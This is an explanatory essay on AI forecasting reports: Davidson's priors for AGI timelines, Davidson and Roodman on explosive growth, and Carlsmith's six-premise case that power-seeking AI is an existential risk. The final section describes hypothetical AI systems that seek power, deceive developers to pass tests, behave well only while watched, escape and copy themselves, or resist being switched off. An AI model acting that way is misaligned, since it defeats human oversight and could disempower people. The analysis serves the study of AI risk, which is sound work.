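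Research in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, and he took this as the normal pace for the fields in his reference classes. He estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, based on the number of peer-reviewed papers in his preferred source. At that pace, each calendar year counts as about two and a half years of ordinary research. The 64 years of failure become about 159, and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40. The chance of success is then 40 / (300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%. Faster growth adds both past failures and future trials, but the added failures have less effect on the estimate because f is so low. Growth estimates based on other sources ranged from 3% to 21% a year, which would give a chance of between 3% and 11% by 2036.

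Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone had used to develop an AI system. To convert between computation and research, he used the image-recognition study that Cotra had used for algorithmic progress. Over seven years, the total amount of AI research had roughly doubled, and the efficiency of computation had doubled about five and a half times because of better algorithms. So he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation.

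Between 1956 and 2020, the price of computation fell by 11 orders of magnitude, and spending on the largest system rose from a notional $1 to $4.6 million, the cost of training GPT-3. Davidson expected the price to fall by two more orders of magnitude by 2036. He put the chance of AGI by that year at 7% if spending reached $100 million and 13% if it reached $100 billion.

Davidson raised his central estimate for the computation version to 15% after considering biological estimates of computation, including Carlsmith's for the brain and Cotra's for evolution. The estimate rose mainly because he gave half the weight to a late start, in which attempts to build AGI hardly counted until developers could afford to run a program that needs as much computation as a brain. This part of the forecast uses Cotra's figures for prices and spending as well as for evolution, so it is not an independent check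 on her work.

For his overall forecast, Davidson assigned a weight to each version and to the possibility that AGI will never arrive. He then reduced the weight of any version under which the failure to build AGI by 2020 was unlikely.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date | 1956 | 1956 (85%) or 2000 (15%) | 1956 (20%) or 2000 (80%) |
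| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

He set the weights by intuition and published an online tool so that readers could try their own.

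### What the reviewers disputed

Davidson thanked four people for reviewing the full report: the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, and Robin Hanson, the economist who had earlier criticised Christiano's account of AI risk.

Reviewers suggested other reference classes, including "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold, and the time between conceiving a technology and building it, such as from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing for the computer or from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers for flight. Davidson replied that he was not sure what first-trial probabilities these would imply. The probabilities could differ widely. The computer took about a century, which suggests a first-trial probability near 1/100, while powered flight took more than two thousand years. Including the ancient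 ambitions would also have added some failures to his list of successful fields.

Hájek and Strasser pointed out that if AGI clearly belonged to one reference class whose members were all about equally hard, a forecaster could be confident about f and should change it slowly. But AGI fits loosely into several classes, and the cases within each vary widely, so a forecaster should learn from failure faster. This supports Davidson's choice of a low number of virtual successes.

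The 1956 start date seems open to challenge, since people have always wanted to automate their work. If the trials began in 5000 BC and every year counted equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be about 0.2% whatever the value of f. Davidson answered that a year in the Bronze Age brought less technical progress than a year in the twentieth century. When he weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, all the years before 1956 counted for only 139 to 220 modern ones. With f at 1/300, including those weighted years lowers the chance by 2036 from 4% to about 3%, while starting in 2000 raises it to 5%. The start date matters much more to someone who thinks AGI is easy, because a high f makes each failure more informative.

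Critics objected more strongly to the idea of a trial. A commenter on Epoch AI's 2022 explainer of the report, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, denied that research has a clear-cut first trial or that anyone could sensibly give it a probability. The commenter wrote that the prior "is not even 'semi-informative', it is useless". Davidson had partly answered this objection. He chose f to match a chance of success over decades, so whether a trial lasts a month or a year makes almost no difference. This doesn't answer critics who think the chance over decades is just as unknowable.

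One of the academic reviewers doubted that the chance of success stays constant. AGI may need several breakthroughs in sequence, and each would change the odds of the next. A government might turn against AI research, or one country might attack another to stop it from getting there first. The reviewer also noticed that if the number of AI researchers kept growing exponentially, there would eventually be more of them than people. (In his forecasts to 2100, Davidson slowed the growth to about 4% after 2036.)

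Davidson had tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These give much lower chances of AGI in the early decades, since nobody could have finished all the steps by 1960. But after a few decades, their estimates are within a factor of two of those from his simpler model, because a forecaster who does not know how many steps remain must consider that only one may remain. He admitted that he had tried only a few such models. The models also leave out wars and bans, so the reviewer's other examples remain unaddressed.

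The same reviewer mainly objected to expressing so much uncertainty as a single number. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a 50% chance of heads, but a gambler might treat them very differently. The reviewer wanted a set of probabilities, each with its own weight, and a rule for making decisions with them. They preferred a rule that picks the action that leaves the least to regret, rather than the one with the best average result.

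Davidson replied that he had begun with the simplest analysis, and that comparing decision rules would mean modelling what people could do about AGI. In his example, investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Four of five equally credible forecasts put AGI far away and one puts it near. Investing is then worth 3/5 on average, less than the 1 from not investing, so someone who maximises the average should not invest. But the largest possible regret is 1 from investing and 2 from not investing, so someone trying to limit regret should invest. For a funder, the choice of decision rule could matter more than whether the probability is 4% or 8%.

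Hanson (2020), in *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, wrote that such work is hard to check. An ideal mathematical paper, he said, states its assumptions and conclusions at the start, so that a reader who trusts the authors can skip the rest, but in less ideal papers "key assumptions are scattered throughout". Davidson's report gives some grounds for this complaint. Its opening summary presents 15% as the central estimate for computation, but only a footnote and the later section on computation state that half the weight behind that estimate is on a late start.

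### What the prior leaves out

Davidson admitted that others would have made different judgments and reached different answers. He also sometimes adjusted the inputs because the resulting forecast looked unreasonable, so the forecast partly reflects what he already found plausible. The report is more useful for showing what someone must believe to reach a given probability than for the 8% itself. The reviewer who disliked single numbers thought Davidson's was probably as reasonable as any other if one had to be given.

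A forecaster who uses only this information must also ignore nearly everything that has happened in AI. At the start of 2026, after five more years without AGI, the calendar-year version gives a probability of 11/379, or about 3%, for AGI by 2036. The figure has fallen since 2020 because fewer years remain, and it would have fallen just as much if AI systems had not improved at all.

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, as published on Coefficient Giving's current website, lists evidence that should move a reader away from the prior. In 2021 AI systems were far from matching people at running a company or doing scientific research, which was a reason to lower the chance of AGI in the next few years. Surveys of AI researchers and Cotra's report were reasons to raise it. Economic history could count either way, depending on whether one looks at the steady growth of the United States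 over 150 years or at the acceleration of the world economy over millennia.

Epoch AI's team reviewed forecasting models and rated Davidson's the best of those based on historical comparison, though it did not necessarily endorse the conclusions. Models based on historical comparison generally gave later dates than models of AI development itself. Cotra's median was 2052, while Davidson's central estimate does not reach 50% this century.

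### The burden of proof

Karnofsky nevertheless used the report to defend an earlier forecast. He discussed it in a Cold Takes piece on the burden of proof, which Open Philanthropy recommends as further reading. Many people feel that a claim as strange as "AI will transform the world this century" needs extraordinary evidence. Karnofsky argued that it does not, because the field is young and growing rapidly.

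The lower a person's starting probability, the stronger the evidence they need to reach Karnofsky's overall estimate of about two-thirds by 2100. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can be used to calculate how strong. A 20% chance means odds of one to four, and two-thirds means odds of two to one, so someone who began at 20% would need evidence that is eight times as likely if AGI is coming this century as if it is not. Someone who began at one in a thousand would need evidence about 2,000 times as likely. For 2036 the two estimates hardly differ, since Davidson's is 8% and Karnofsky's is "more than 10%".

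Karnofsky was forecasting transformative AI, which might arrive without AGI, so the prior for his claim should if anything be higher. The argument also holds under large changes to the inputs. Starting from Davidson's low estimate of 5% by 2100, Karnofsky would need evidence 38 times as likely if his claim is true as if it is false. Even an f of 1/3000, Davidson's lower bound from the record of ambitious research fields, gives 2.5% in the calendar-year version, which would require evidence nearly 80 times as likely.

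All these figures depend on grouping AI research with physics, medicine and the other fields on Davidson's list of successes. A sceptic who thinks it has more in common with the search for immortality can start from a much lower probability and continue to demand extraordinary evidence. Davidson preferred his own comparison because experts consider AGI feasible and well-funded laboratories are trying to build it.

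## Whether AI could cause explosive economic growth

Economics might give sceptics a reason to keep demanding extraordinary evidence for transformative AI this century. Cotra's draft defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster. If economists had strong grounds to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100, those would also be grounds to rule out such AI this century. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) looked for such grounds and found none. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. He built on a study of economic history that his colleague David Roodman had finished a year earlier.

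### Twelve thousand years of growth

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, with little sign of speeding up. But by Davidson's figures, the world economy's growth rate took about 6,000 years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, and then only a few hundred years to reach 3%.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, asked what someone would forecast from this long record alone. At the centre of his model is a simple equation:

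**Growth rate = s × Y^B**

Y is the world's output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. Growth is steady if B is zero and speeds up as the economy gets bigger if B is positive. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, and each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, so output reaches infinity on a particular date. The table follows the equation from 2019 to Roodman's median date of 2047, leaving out the random shocks in his full model.

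| World output compared with 2019 | Growth rate per year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 6.5% | 2019 |
| 2 times | 9.5% | 2028 |
| 4 times | 14% | 2034 |
| 8 times | 20% | 2038 |
| 16 times | 30% | 2041 |
| 1,024 times | 290% | 2046 |

Such equations have misled people before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, families became smaller and growth slowed to about 1% a year.

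Roodman's full model also allows for depreciation and for random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. He fitted it to estimates of world output that rise from $1.6 billion a year in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019. Most of the observations fall near the middle of the range the model predicts for them. The standard error on the 2047 date is about eight years, and the chance in the model that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. When he added much older data or changed how often he sampled the years after 1950, the date ranged from 2041 to 2060.

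Starting from a million years ago, the fitted model gives a 98% chance that the human economy never takes off, although it did. Roodman suggested that humanity may have been very lucky, or that the model may leave out something important, such as the invention of language.

Roodman did not expect infinite output, which is physically impossible. He thought the projection might still point in the right direction, and that AI was the most likely cause of a large increase. In another version of the paper, he let economic activity affect the supply of natural resources, and explosive growth could then destroy resources it depended on and lead to collapse. He concluded that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast for 2047.

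### How ideas and people fed each other

Roodman's equation describes the acceleration, and Davidson wanted to know what caused it and why it stopped. His answer relies on the economist Paul Romer's point that only one factory can use a given machine at a time, but any number can use the same idea. Doubling the number of factories and workers can therefore double output without new ideas, and any new ideas raise output further.

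For most of history, extra output fed a larger population, which had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. From about 1880, people in richer countries responded to rising incomes by having fewer children. Extra output still made people richer and better educated, but it no longer increased the population, so this feedback loop broke. AI that could do the work of people would restore the loop, because companies could use extra output to build more AI workers, which would produce more ideas.

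A standard production function shows why this matters:

**Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)**

Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. Technology improves through research, but each improvement makes the next one harder:

**Yearly improvement in A = A^φ × research effort**

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated φ at –2.1 from American data. At that value, the total research ever done must grow about 8.6-fold for technology to double. Suppose that this total and every input that extra output can provide grow 8.6-fold.

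| What extra output adds to | Growth in output | Output per unit of capital | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and people (before about 1880) | 17-fold | Doubles | Speeds up |
| Capital alone (since then) | 4-fold | Halves | Slows down |
| Capital and AI workers | 17-fold | Doubles | Speeds up |

The fourth column follows from the third. Ignoring depreciation, if people always invest the same share of output, doubling the output from each unit of capital roughly doubles the growth rate of the capital stock, and halving that output halves the growth rate.

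Growth can still be steady without the loop if the number of researchers rises for some other reason. Suppose it rises by 4.3% a year, the American rate Davidson used in his earlier report. Technology then improves by 4.3 / 3.1, or about 1.4% a year, and income per person grows by about 2%, much as it has in the United States. If the number of researchers rose by only 1% a year, income per person would grow by about 0.5%. Davidson expects population growth to slow this century, so he thinks that without advanced AI, economic growth is more likely to fall than to hold steady.

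In this simple version, growth speeds up once the work that only people can do accounts for less than about a third of output, down from two-thirds, so AI would not have to take over every job. But the production function assumes that enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of another, and some economists reject that assumption.

Davidson's best historical evidence for the link between people and ideas comes from the economist Michael Kremer. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off five regions from one another (Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island). By 1500, the regions ranked in exactly the same order by level of technology as they had by population 10,000 years earlier. Two random rankings of five regions would match exactly 1 time in 120. This is suggestive, but there are only five cases, and Davidson listed the search for other explanations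 as further work.

### Davidson's probability

Davidson put the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time to cause explosive growth by 2100 at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then do so at more than a third. Multiplying these gives a chance of explosive growth of more than 10%. In his guide to the appendices, he gives a figure of about 30%. The two figures are consistent because the first is only a lower bound, but a reader who sees only one will get a different impression of his view.

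Davidson took his estimates of the chance of developing the necessary AI by 2080 from other sources. A survey of AI practitioners gave about 30% or 60%, depending on how the question was worded, Cotra's model gave about 70%, and Davidson's own study of past research efforts gave about 15%. The growth report is therefore not separate evidence that such AI will arrive soon, and it supports Karnofsky's case only by removing an objection to it.

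### Objections from steady growth

All the economists in the largest survey Davidson found thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. Their average forecast was 2.1%. If their answers follow a bell curve, as they seem to, they imply that the chance of explosive growth is far below 1%.

Davidson thought the survey was weaker evidence than it looked. The organisers had shown the economists data only from 1900 onwards and had not asked about AI or about outcomes with less than a 10% chance. The economists rated their own expertise on the question at 6 out of 10. Many formal forecasts also assume that technology will improve at a constant rate. Two statistical forecasts he examined put 30% growth more than 25 standard deviations from the average because they assumed that growth always returns to the same long-run rate.

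He also argued that steady growth is surprisingly hard to explain. In most models that try to explain technological progress, growth is steady only if some quantity has exactly the right value, and otherwise it speeds up or dies away. Roodman similarly found that growth in his theoretical model is steady only if the modeller assumes that some input grows steadily on its own. This makes it less safe to assume that the steady growth of the past 150 years will continue, though it does not favour acceleration over decline.

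Some people object that no country has ever grown at close to 30% a year. Davidson answered that an economist in 1750 could have used the same argument to rule out 3%. One of the economists who reviewed the report found this unconvincing, because the tenfold increase in growth rates depends on how slow early growth was, which nobody knows well. If it was close to zero, growth has increased by an almost unlimited factor, and the same argument would make 300% plausible too. History clearly shows only an increase of about three percentage points.

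The reviewer also asked readers to picture 30% annual growth, which would raise income per person about 700-fold in 25 years, whereas American income today is roughly 100 times what a person needs to survive. Davidson accepted that this criticism weakened his argument, but noted that someone in 1600 could have said the same about a forecast of 3% growth. He also replied that much early progress had gone into supporting more people instead of making each of them richer. I think the reviewer has the stronger argument on the narrower point.

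 The history of growth rates can stop someone from dismissing 30% out of hand, but it says little about how likely 30% is.

The long slowdown also counts against Roodman's equation. His model gives a median growth rate of about 7% for 2020, more than double the actual rate. When he fitted it to income per person in France, every observation after 1870 fell below the predicted median. Davidson's variant, which starts from today's growth rate, moves the median date for 30% growth from 2043 to 2082, with an 80% range from 2035 to 2870. Falling fertility could explain the slowdown, but if it does, growth should not be expected to speed up again until AI can replace workers.

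### Ideas that are harder to find

The estimate by Bloom and colleagues implies that research becomes harder very quickly, which seems to threaten the whole argument. Davidson replied that the models already include this growing difficulty. A fast-growing population of AI researchers could make up for it, as the table of the three cases shows.

But growth could accelerate without becoming explosive this century. Roodman calculated that his fit to the long record implies roughly constant returns to investment in technology, with φ at about 0.2. When he adapted the method of Bloom and colleagues to his own model, he got about –3 from modern American data. At the lower value, a fully automated economy starting at 3% growth would take well over a century to reach 30%. Explosive growth by 2100 would therefore probably require AI to raise the growth rate sharply at the outset, for instance because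 companies can copy AI workers much more cheaply than families can raise and educate people.

Philippe Aghion and colleagues described a less favourable case, in which AI does all the research but people still have to produce the goods. In that case, growth slows over time if φ is below zero. Davidson thought that AI able to do all research would soon work out how to automate production too. He added that research on computer chips and machine learning software seems to have much better returns, with φ at about 0.8, so the number and quality of AI workers could grow quickly even if progress elsewhere was slow.

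### Tasks that AI cannot do

Aghion and colleagues also modelled an economy in which every task is essential. In Davidson's example, if machines make bread and cheese instantly but a person still has to put them together, sandwiches are made only as fast as that person works. Such a bottleneck would explain why a century of automation has not made growth faster.

One of the model's authors, who had also objected to the tenfold argument as a reviewer, thought this was the main reason to doubt explosive growth. Farming improved so much that in 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. But as corn became cheap, agriculture shrank from about half of the American economy to a couple of per cent, and spending moved to things that people had not learned to produce so easily. The reviewer expected whatever AI does well to shrink as a share of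 the economy in the same way.

The reviewer calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson calculated a fourfold rise, using a value he considered standard for how well one task can substitute for another. The table extends both calculations to larger shares of tasks and shows how long it would take to reach each gain at 30% growth a year.

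| Share of tasks AI does without limit | Total gain, Davidson's value | Total gain, reviewer's value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4-fold (5 years) | 1.5-fold (under 2 years) |
| 90% | 100-fold (18 years) | 4-fold (5 years) |
| 99% | 10,000-fold (35 years) | 15-fold (10 years) |

With either value, a few remaining tasks would eventually stop explosive growth but might not prevent a burst of it. The reviewer also found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than a century of it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long the growth would last, which Davidson's definition of explosive growth does not settle.

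Davidson doubted that any task would remain unautomated for long. Once so much else was automated, enormous effort could go into the remaining tasks, or companies could reorganise their work to avoid them. Customers may insist on human carers, priests or athletes, but he thought a group without that preference could grow explosively by itself. He also thought governments would probably not let their spending on military technology, which AI could automate, shrink towards nothing.

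### Physical and political limits

Some economists distrust any model in which output becomes infinite. Robert Solow complained about forecasts that a quantity will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Davidson replied that many good theories fail outside a limited range, and that some models of full automation produce very fast growth without output becoming infinite. Even if technology stopped improving, an economy of machines that build machines could keep growing quickly until it ran short of materials or energy.

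Other limits could take effect much sooner. Governments may restrict AI, mines take time to open, and scientists have to wait for experimental results. The reviewer gave the example of an AI that needs a larger particle collider to choose between its theories. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster and might worsen traffic. Pilots, doctors and lawyers would also resist technology that made their skills worthless.

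Davidson suggested that much of the growth might not require new infrastructure. World output is about $10,000 per person, and some people already consume more than $1 million a year. If AI let everyone consume that much, output would rise 100-fold, equivalent to almost 18 years of growth at 30% a year. AI could also provide expert medical advice, teaching and therapy to anyone who wanted them. The reviewer answered that poor countries already fail to use much existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and that Davidson had not explained how AI would solve those problems. Davidson replied that a shortage of skilled workers also keeps countries poor, and AI could help with that directly.

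Davidson also replied that one country willing to remove the obstacles would be enough, that some large economies have already grown by 10% a year while catching up with richer ones, and that managers run companies growing at 30%. He put the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than half, but admitted that he had spent very little time on the question. This is probably the weakest part of his report, because his overall probability depends directly on that judgment.

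### Poor data about the distant past

Nobody measured world output before modern times. Estimates of ancient population rarely differ by more than 30%, but that is mainly because their authors borrowed from one another. Roodman assumed that people in 10,000 BCE lived on $400 a year, and he filled gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. His figures therefore show average income falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death made surviving Europeans richer.

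To test how much this mattered, he raised all his estimates and then lowered them, changing the oldest by a factor of almost three and the newest by about 1%. The median date of the explosion stayed between 2043 and 2050. The date hardly moved because growth was certainly much slower in ancient times than it is now, and any curve of this kind that fits both periods turns sharply upwards.

The test cannot show that growth sped up gradually, as the theory of people and ideas requires. Garfinkel, who reviewed drafts of Davidson's report, had studied the same history at greater length and proposed a different account, in which growth rose in a single slow step between about 1500 and 1900. Davidson accepted that growth might have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600. He also noted that growth around the industrial revolution was faster than Roodman's model predicts, which fits Garfinkel's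 account better.

Davidson still thought the theory explained an important part of the record. When he fitted Roodman's model only to data from 1300 onwards, the probability of explosive growth by 2100 was above 50%. But a single step between 1500 and 1900 would also make a curve fitted to those years rise steeply, so this result does not favor either account. His stronger reply was that someone who believes in a single step needs a reason to think there will not be another. Garfinkel's account removes much of the support for a particular date, but it does not rule out explosive growth.

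### What growth figures can show

If explosive growth were close, some signs of it should already be visible. The economist William Nordhaus looked for them in American data up to about 2014, using seven tests of such things as wages, productivity and capital owners' share of income. Five suggested that the economy was not moving towards explosive growth, and the other two suggested that it would not get there until about 2100. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt explosive growth before 2040, but only a weak reason to doubt it after 2050, because a new technology can take decades to affect national statistics.

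Growth figures are even less useful for testing his main claim, which is about what would happen if AI could replace most workers. He and the economists he disagrees with both expect ordinary growth until then. If AI took over a large share of production and research and growth still stayed near 3%, that would be strong evidence for bottlenecks.

The reviewer thinks computers have already provided a mild version of this test. The number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by more than 30% a year, and computers now help with almost every kind of work, yet American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. Davidson attributes this to computers leaving too much of the work to people, and the figures so far fit his explanation equally well.

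## The six-premise argument that power-seeking AI is an existential risk

Rapid growth would show that AI had become powerful, and people might welcome it if the AI did what they wanted. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered what could happen if it did not. He released the report as a draft in April 2021 and set out the worry as six premises about the period up to 2070:

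1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Safe versions, which would never seek power in unintended ways once in use, will be much harder to build than unsafe versions that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
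5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to find out whether the premises were true.

### The systems he had in mind

The argument applies only to systems with three properties. The first is advanced capability: the system outperforms the best people at tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Carlsmith deliberately set this standard below AGI. A system that could design a new virus might be very dangerous even if it could do little else. Several smaller systems working together can also meet the standard.

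A system engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans for achieving an objective. People do this when they arrange a trip from New York to San Francisco. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, also plans, but a thermostat does not. A language model that writes a good business plan on request doesn't qualify unless it chooses its output to advance some objective. Carlsmith required only that a system behave enough like a planner for people to predict what it will do by treating it as one. It doesn't need to have one fixed goal or maximise anything.

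A system has strategic awareness if its model of the world is broad and accurate enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board.

A system with all three properties could recognise that power would help it and try to gain it. Carlsmith thought this made it unlike other dangerous technology. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. He expected that people could usually notice and contain an AI system that did harm without seeking power, because it would not try to stop them.

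### Whether anyone will build them

Carlsmith put the chance that such systems will be feasible by 2070 at 65%. He could imagine a somewhat lower figure, but thought anything below 10% would be "weirdly confident". He spent little time on this premise. He cited surveys of AI researchers and forecasts on Metaculus, and relied partly on his colleagues' work, including Cotra's biological anchors model, which put the chance of transformative AI by that date above 65%. Doubts about that model therefore also affect this premise, though readers can easily substitute their own forecast.

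Carlsmith put the chance of strong incentives to build advanced AI systems that plan at 80%, mainly because planning is useful. Anyone who runs a company or a research programme has to choose actions by their likely results, often in situations too unfamiliar for trial and error. Planning might also come as a side effect. The cheapest way to automate many jobs may be to train one general planner and adapt it, or a sophisticated system may learn to plan without its developers intending it. Carlsmith counted these cases as incentives too, writing that if people want tables and the only affordable wood is flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables.

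Most of the other 20% covers the possibility that few important tasks need this combination of abilities. Carlsmith thought people had been bad at predicting which human abilities a machine would need for a given job. Self-driving cars, for example, had operated with little broad understanding of their situation. Companies might need only collections of specialised tools.

But a collection of tools can together be a planner. One program might propose business strategies, a second predict their effect on earnings, and a third judge whether they are legal. No single program plans how to make the company rich, but the three together do. People could check the work at each stage, though Carlsmith expected pressure to take people out of the process as the machines got faster.

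### Why safe systems might be harder to build

Carlsmith called behaviour misaligned if the designers did not intend it and it results from a problem with the system's objectives. Such behaviour is more like an employee stealing from the company than one giving a bad presentation, because the thief succeeds at something the employer did not want, while the presenter fails at the job.

Most misaligned behaviour would not threaten humanity, so the argument needs a further hypothesis, known as instrumental convergence, to connect faulty objectives with power-seeking. Power helps with almost any objective, so a strategically aware planner with a faulty objective will tend to seek power. It may try to stay in operation, keep people from changing its objectives, or acquire money and computers. Carlsmith saw a simple version of this in an OpenAI experiment in which AI players learned hide-and-seek.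 OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, but both sides learned to control the blocks and ramps in the arena.

Carlsmith treated the hypothesis as an empirical claim about the systems developers would actually train, so it could be false. He imagined an AI system that runs an electricity grid and wrongly sends all the power to one of two towns during storms. It might plan cleverly to do this without considering whether to hack into more computers. Training could produce such a system, because developers would penalise any power-seeking they saw. But he was doubtful, because the system would have to keep overlooking an option that it understood and that would help it.

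Some critics of the hypothesis point out that most people do not devote their lives to getting power. Carlsmith answered that this depends on how hard power is to get. Few people try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

If the hypothesis is right, developers need to give their systems the right objectives, and Carlsmith described two ways this can go wrong. Developers may reward something that only resembles what they want. When researchers trained a simulated hand to grasp an object by asking people to rate its attempts, it learned to hover where it appeared to be grasping the object. Even if developers measure success perfectly, the system can learn a different objective that happened to bring success in training. In one simulation, creatures that could hide from predators in trees evolved such a strong attraction to trees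 that they stayed in them and starved once they were past reproductive age.

Developers could also make a system safer without perfecting its objectives. They could give it only short-term goals, which leave less time for gathering power, or restrict it to a narrow speciality. They could also limit its opportunities, as an employer might keep a self-interested contractor away from the company's bank account. Carlsmith thought all of these might help, but he worried that they would work less well as systems became more capable, just as withholding access wouldn't stop a contractor who could hack into the account. He also worried that customers would want systems with long-term goals and broad skills.

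Engineers have made other dangerous technologies safe, but they had advantages that AI developers may lack. Engineers understand the physical principles that keep a bridge standing, whereas developers can train a neural network without knowing how it works. Unlike a bridge, an AI system might also behave safely only while it is being tested. Carlsmith cited a simulation by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who tested digital organisms and deleted any that reproduced too fast. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing until it was over. Engineers also improved aeroplanes by learning from crashes, each of which did limited harm. An AI system that had escaped and copied itself would be more like an engineered virus, which becomes harder to contain as it spreads.

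Despite all this, Carlsmith put the chance that safe systems will be much harder to build at only 40%. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would not seek power in any physically possible situation. But the premise is only about building systems that will not seek power in the situations they actually encounter, and he found it much harder to judge how difficult that would be. Strong penalties for visible power-seeking might help a lot, especially if developers kept control over a system's abilities and surroundings.

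### Why anyone would use a dangerous system

Carlsmith asked why anyone would build and switch on a disastrous machine, as the designers do in the paperclip story. If household robots kept killing people's cats, companies would have trouble selling them. Executives also have strong reasons to avoid lawsuits, regulation and their own deaths. So he was less concerned about systems that obviously misbehave than about useful ones that pass their tests and seek power later.

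A system could pass its tests by deceiving its developers. If deployment would give it more influence, it has a reason to behave well until then. Carlsmith did not think deception was necessary, though. A system may behave well in every test and then meet a situation nobody thought to test, or gain a new ability after its release.

People might also take the risk knowingly. Carlsmith compared the systems to genetically engineered chimpanzees, cleverer than people, that scientists keep in a laboratory and reward with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees do not care about being helpful and would take power if that got them more food, but they can design vaccines and winning election campaigns. During a pandemic, the pressure to use them would be enormous, and a politician who refused their help might lose to one who accepted it.

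Someone who releases a risky system gets the profit or the military advantage, while everyone else bears most of the risk. The more companies and governments can build such systems, the more likely it is that at least one will be reckless. The others may then have to cut back on safety to keep up. Carlsmith acknowledged that regulation and legal liability keep many competitive industries from being reckless, and that only experience would show whether AI was like them.

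He gave a 65% chance that some systems would then seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He left a 35% chance that this wouldn't happen, mainly because smaller failures would probably come first and might lead people to act, and because companies and governments would have strong reasons to avoid such an expensive mistake.

### Whether people could stop them

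Unlike Bostrom and Yudkowsky's standard story, Carlsmith's argument does not assume that progress would be sudden, that AI would rapidly improve itself, or that one system would come to dominate. People could lose control to many competing AI systems of similar ability. He pointed out that chimpanzees have little influence over the world even though no single human rules it.

If progress is gradual, people should get warnings, because developers would catch early systems lying or trying to escape. Carlsmith thought this would help but might not be enough. A developer who punishes a system for lying may teach it to tell only the lies that nobody will detect. More capable systems would get caught less often, so the problem might seem to be going away while it was getting worse. People also do not always act on a warning they believe. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896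 and began to agree on the danger in the 1980s, but emissions were still causing harm decades later.

He also thought that many attempts to seize power would fail. A system that can outperform any individual may still lose to a large organisation with good technology, including safe AI. It might need laboratories, factories or large amounts of computing power, which are hard to acquire secretly. A serious accident could also lead governments to ban whole classes of system. Societies have held back from human cloning, and some countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents. Carlsmith estimated a 40% chance that a trillion-dollar failure would grow into permanent disempowerment.

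Carlsmith assigned a 95% probability to the last premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and said he had not thought about it much. Someone could reject it by arguing that the AI systems would create a good future, perhaps because all intelligent beings eventually value the same things. He did not expect that. He allowed that sharing power with AI might one day be right, particularly if AI systems are conscious, but he wanted people to choose it deliberately.

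### Multiplying the premises

Because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, multiplying all six gives the chance that the whole sequence happens.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | 21% |
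| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. Even someone confident that humanity would recover could read the fourth row as giving at least a 13.5% chance of an enormously expensive AI disaster by 2070.

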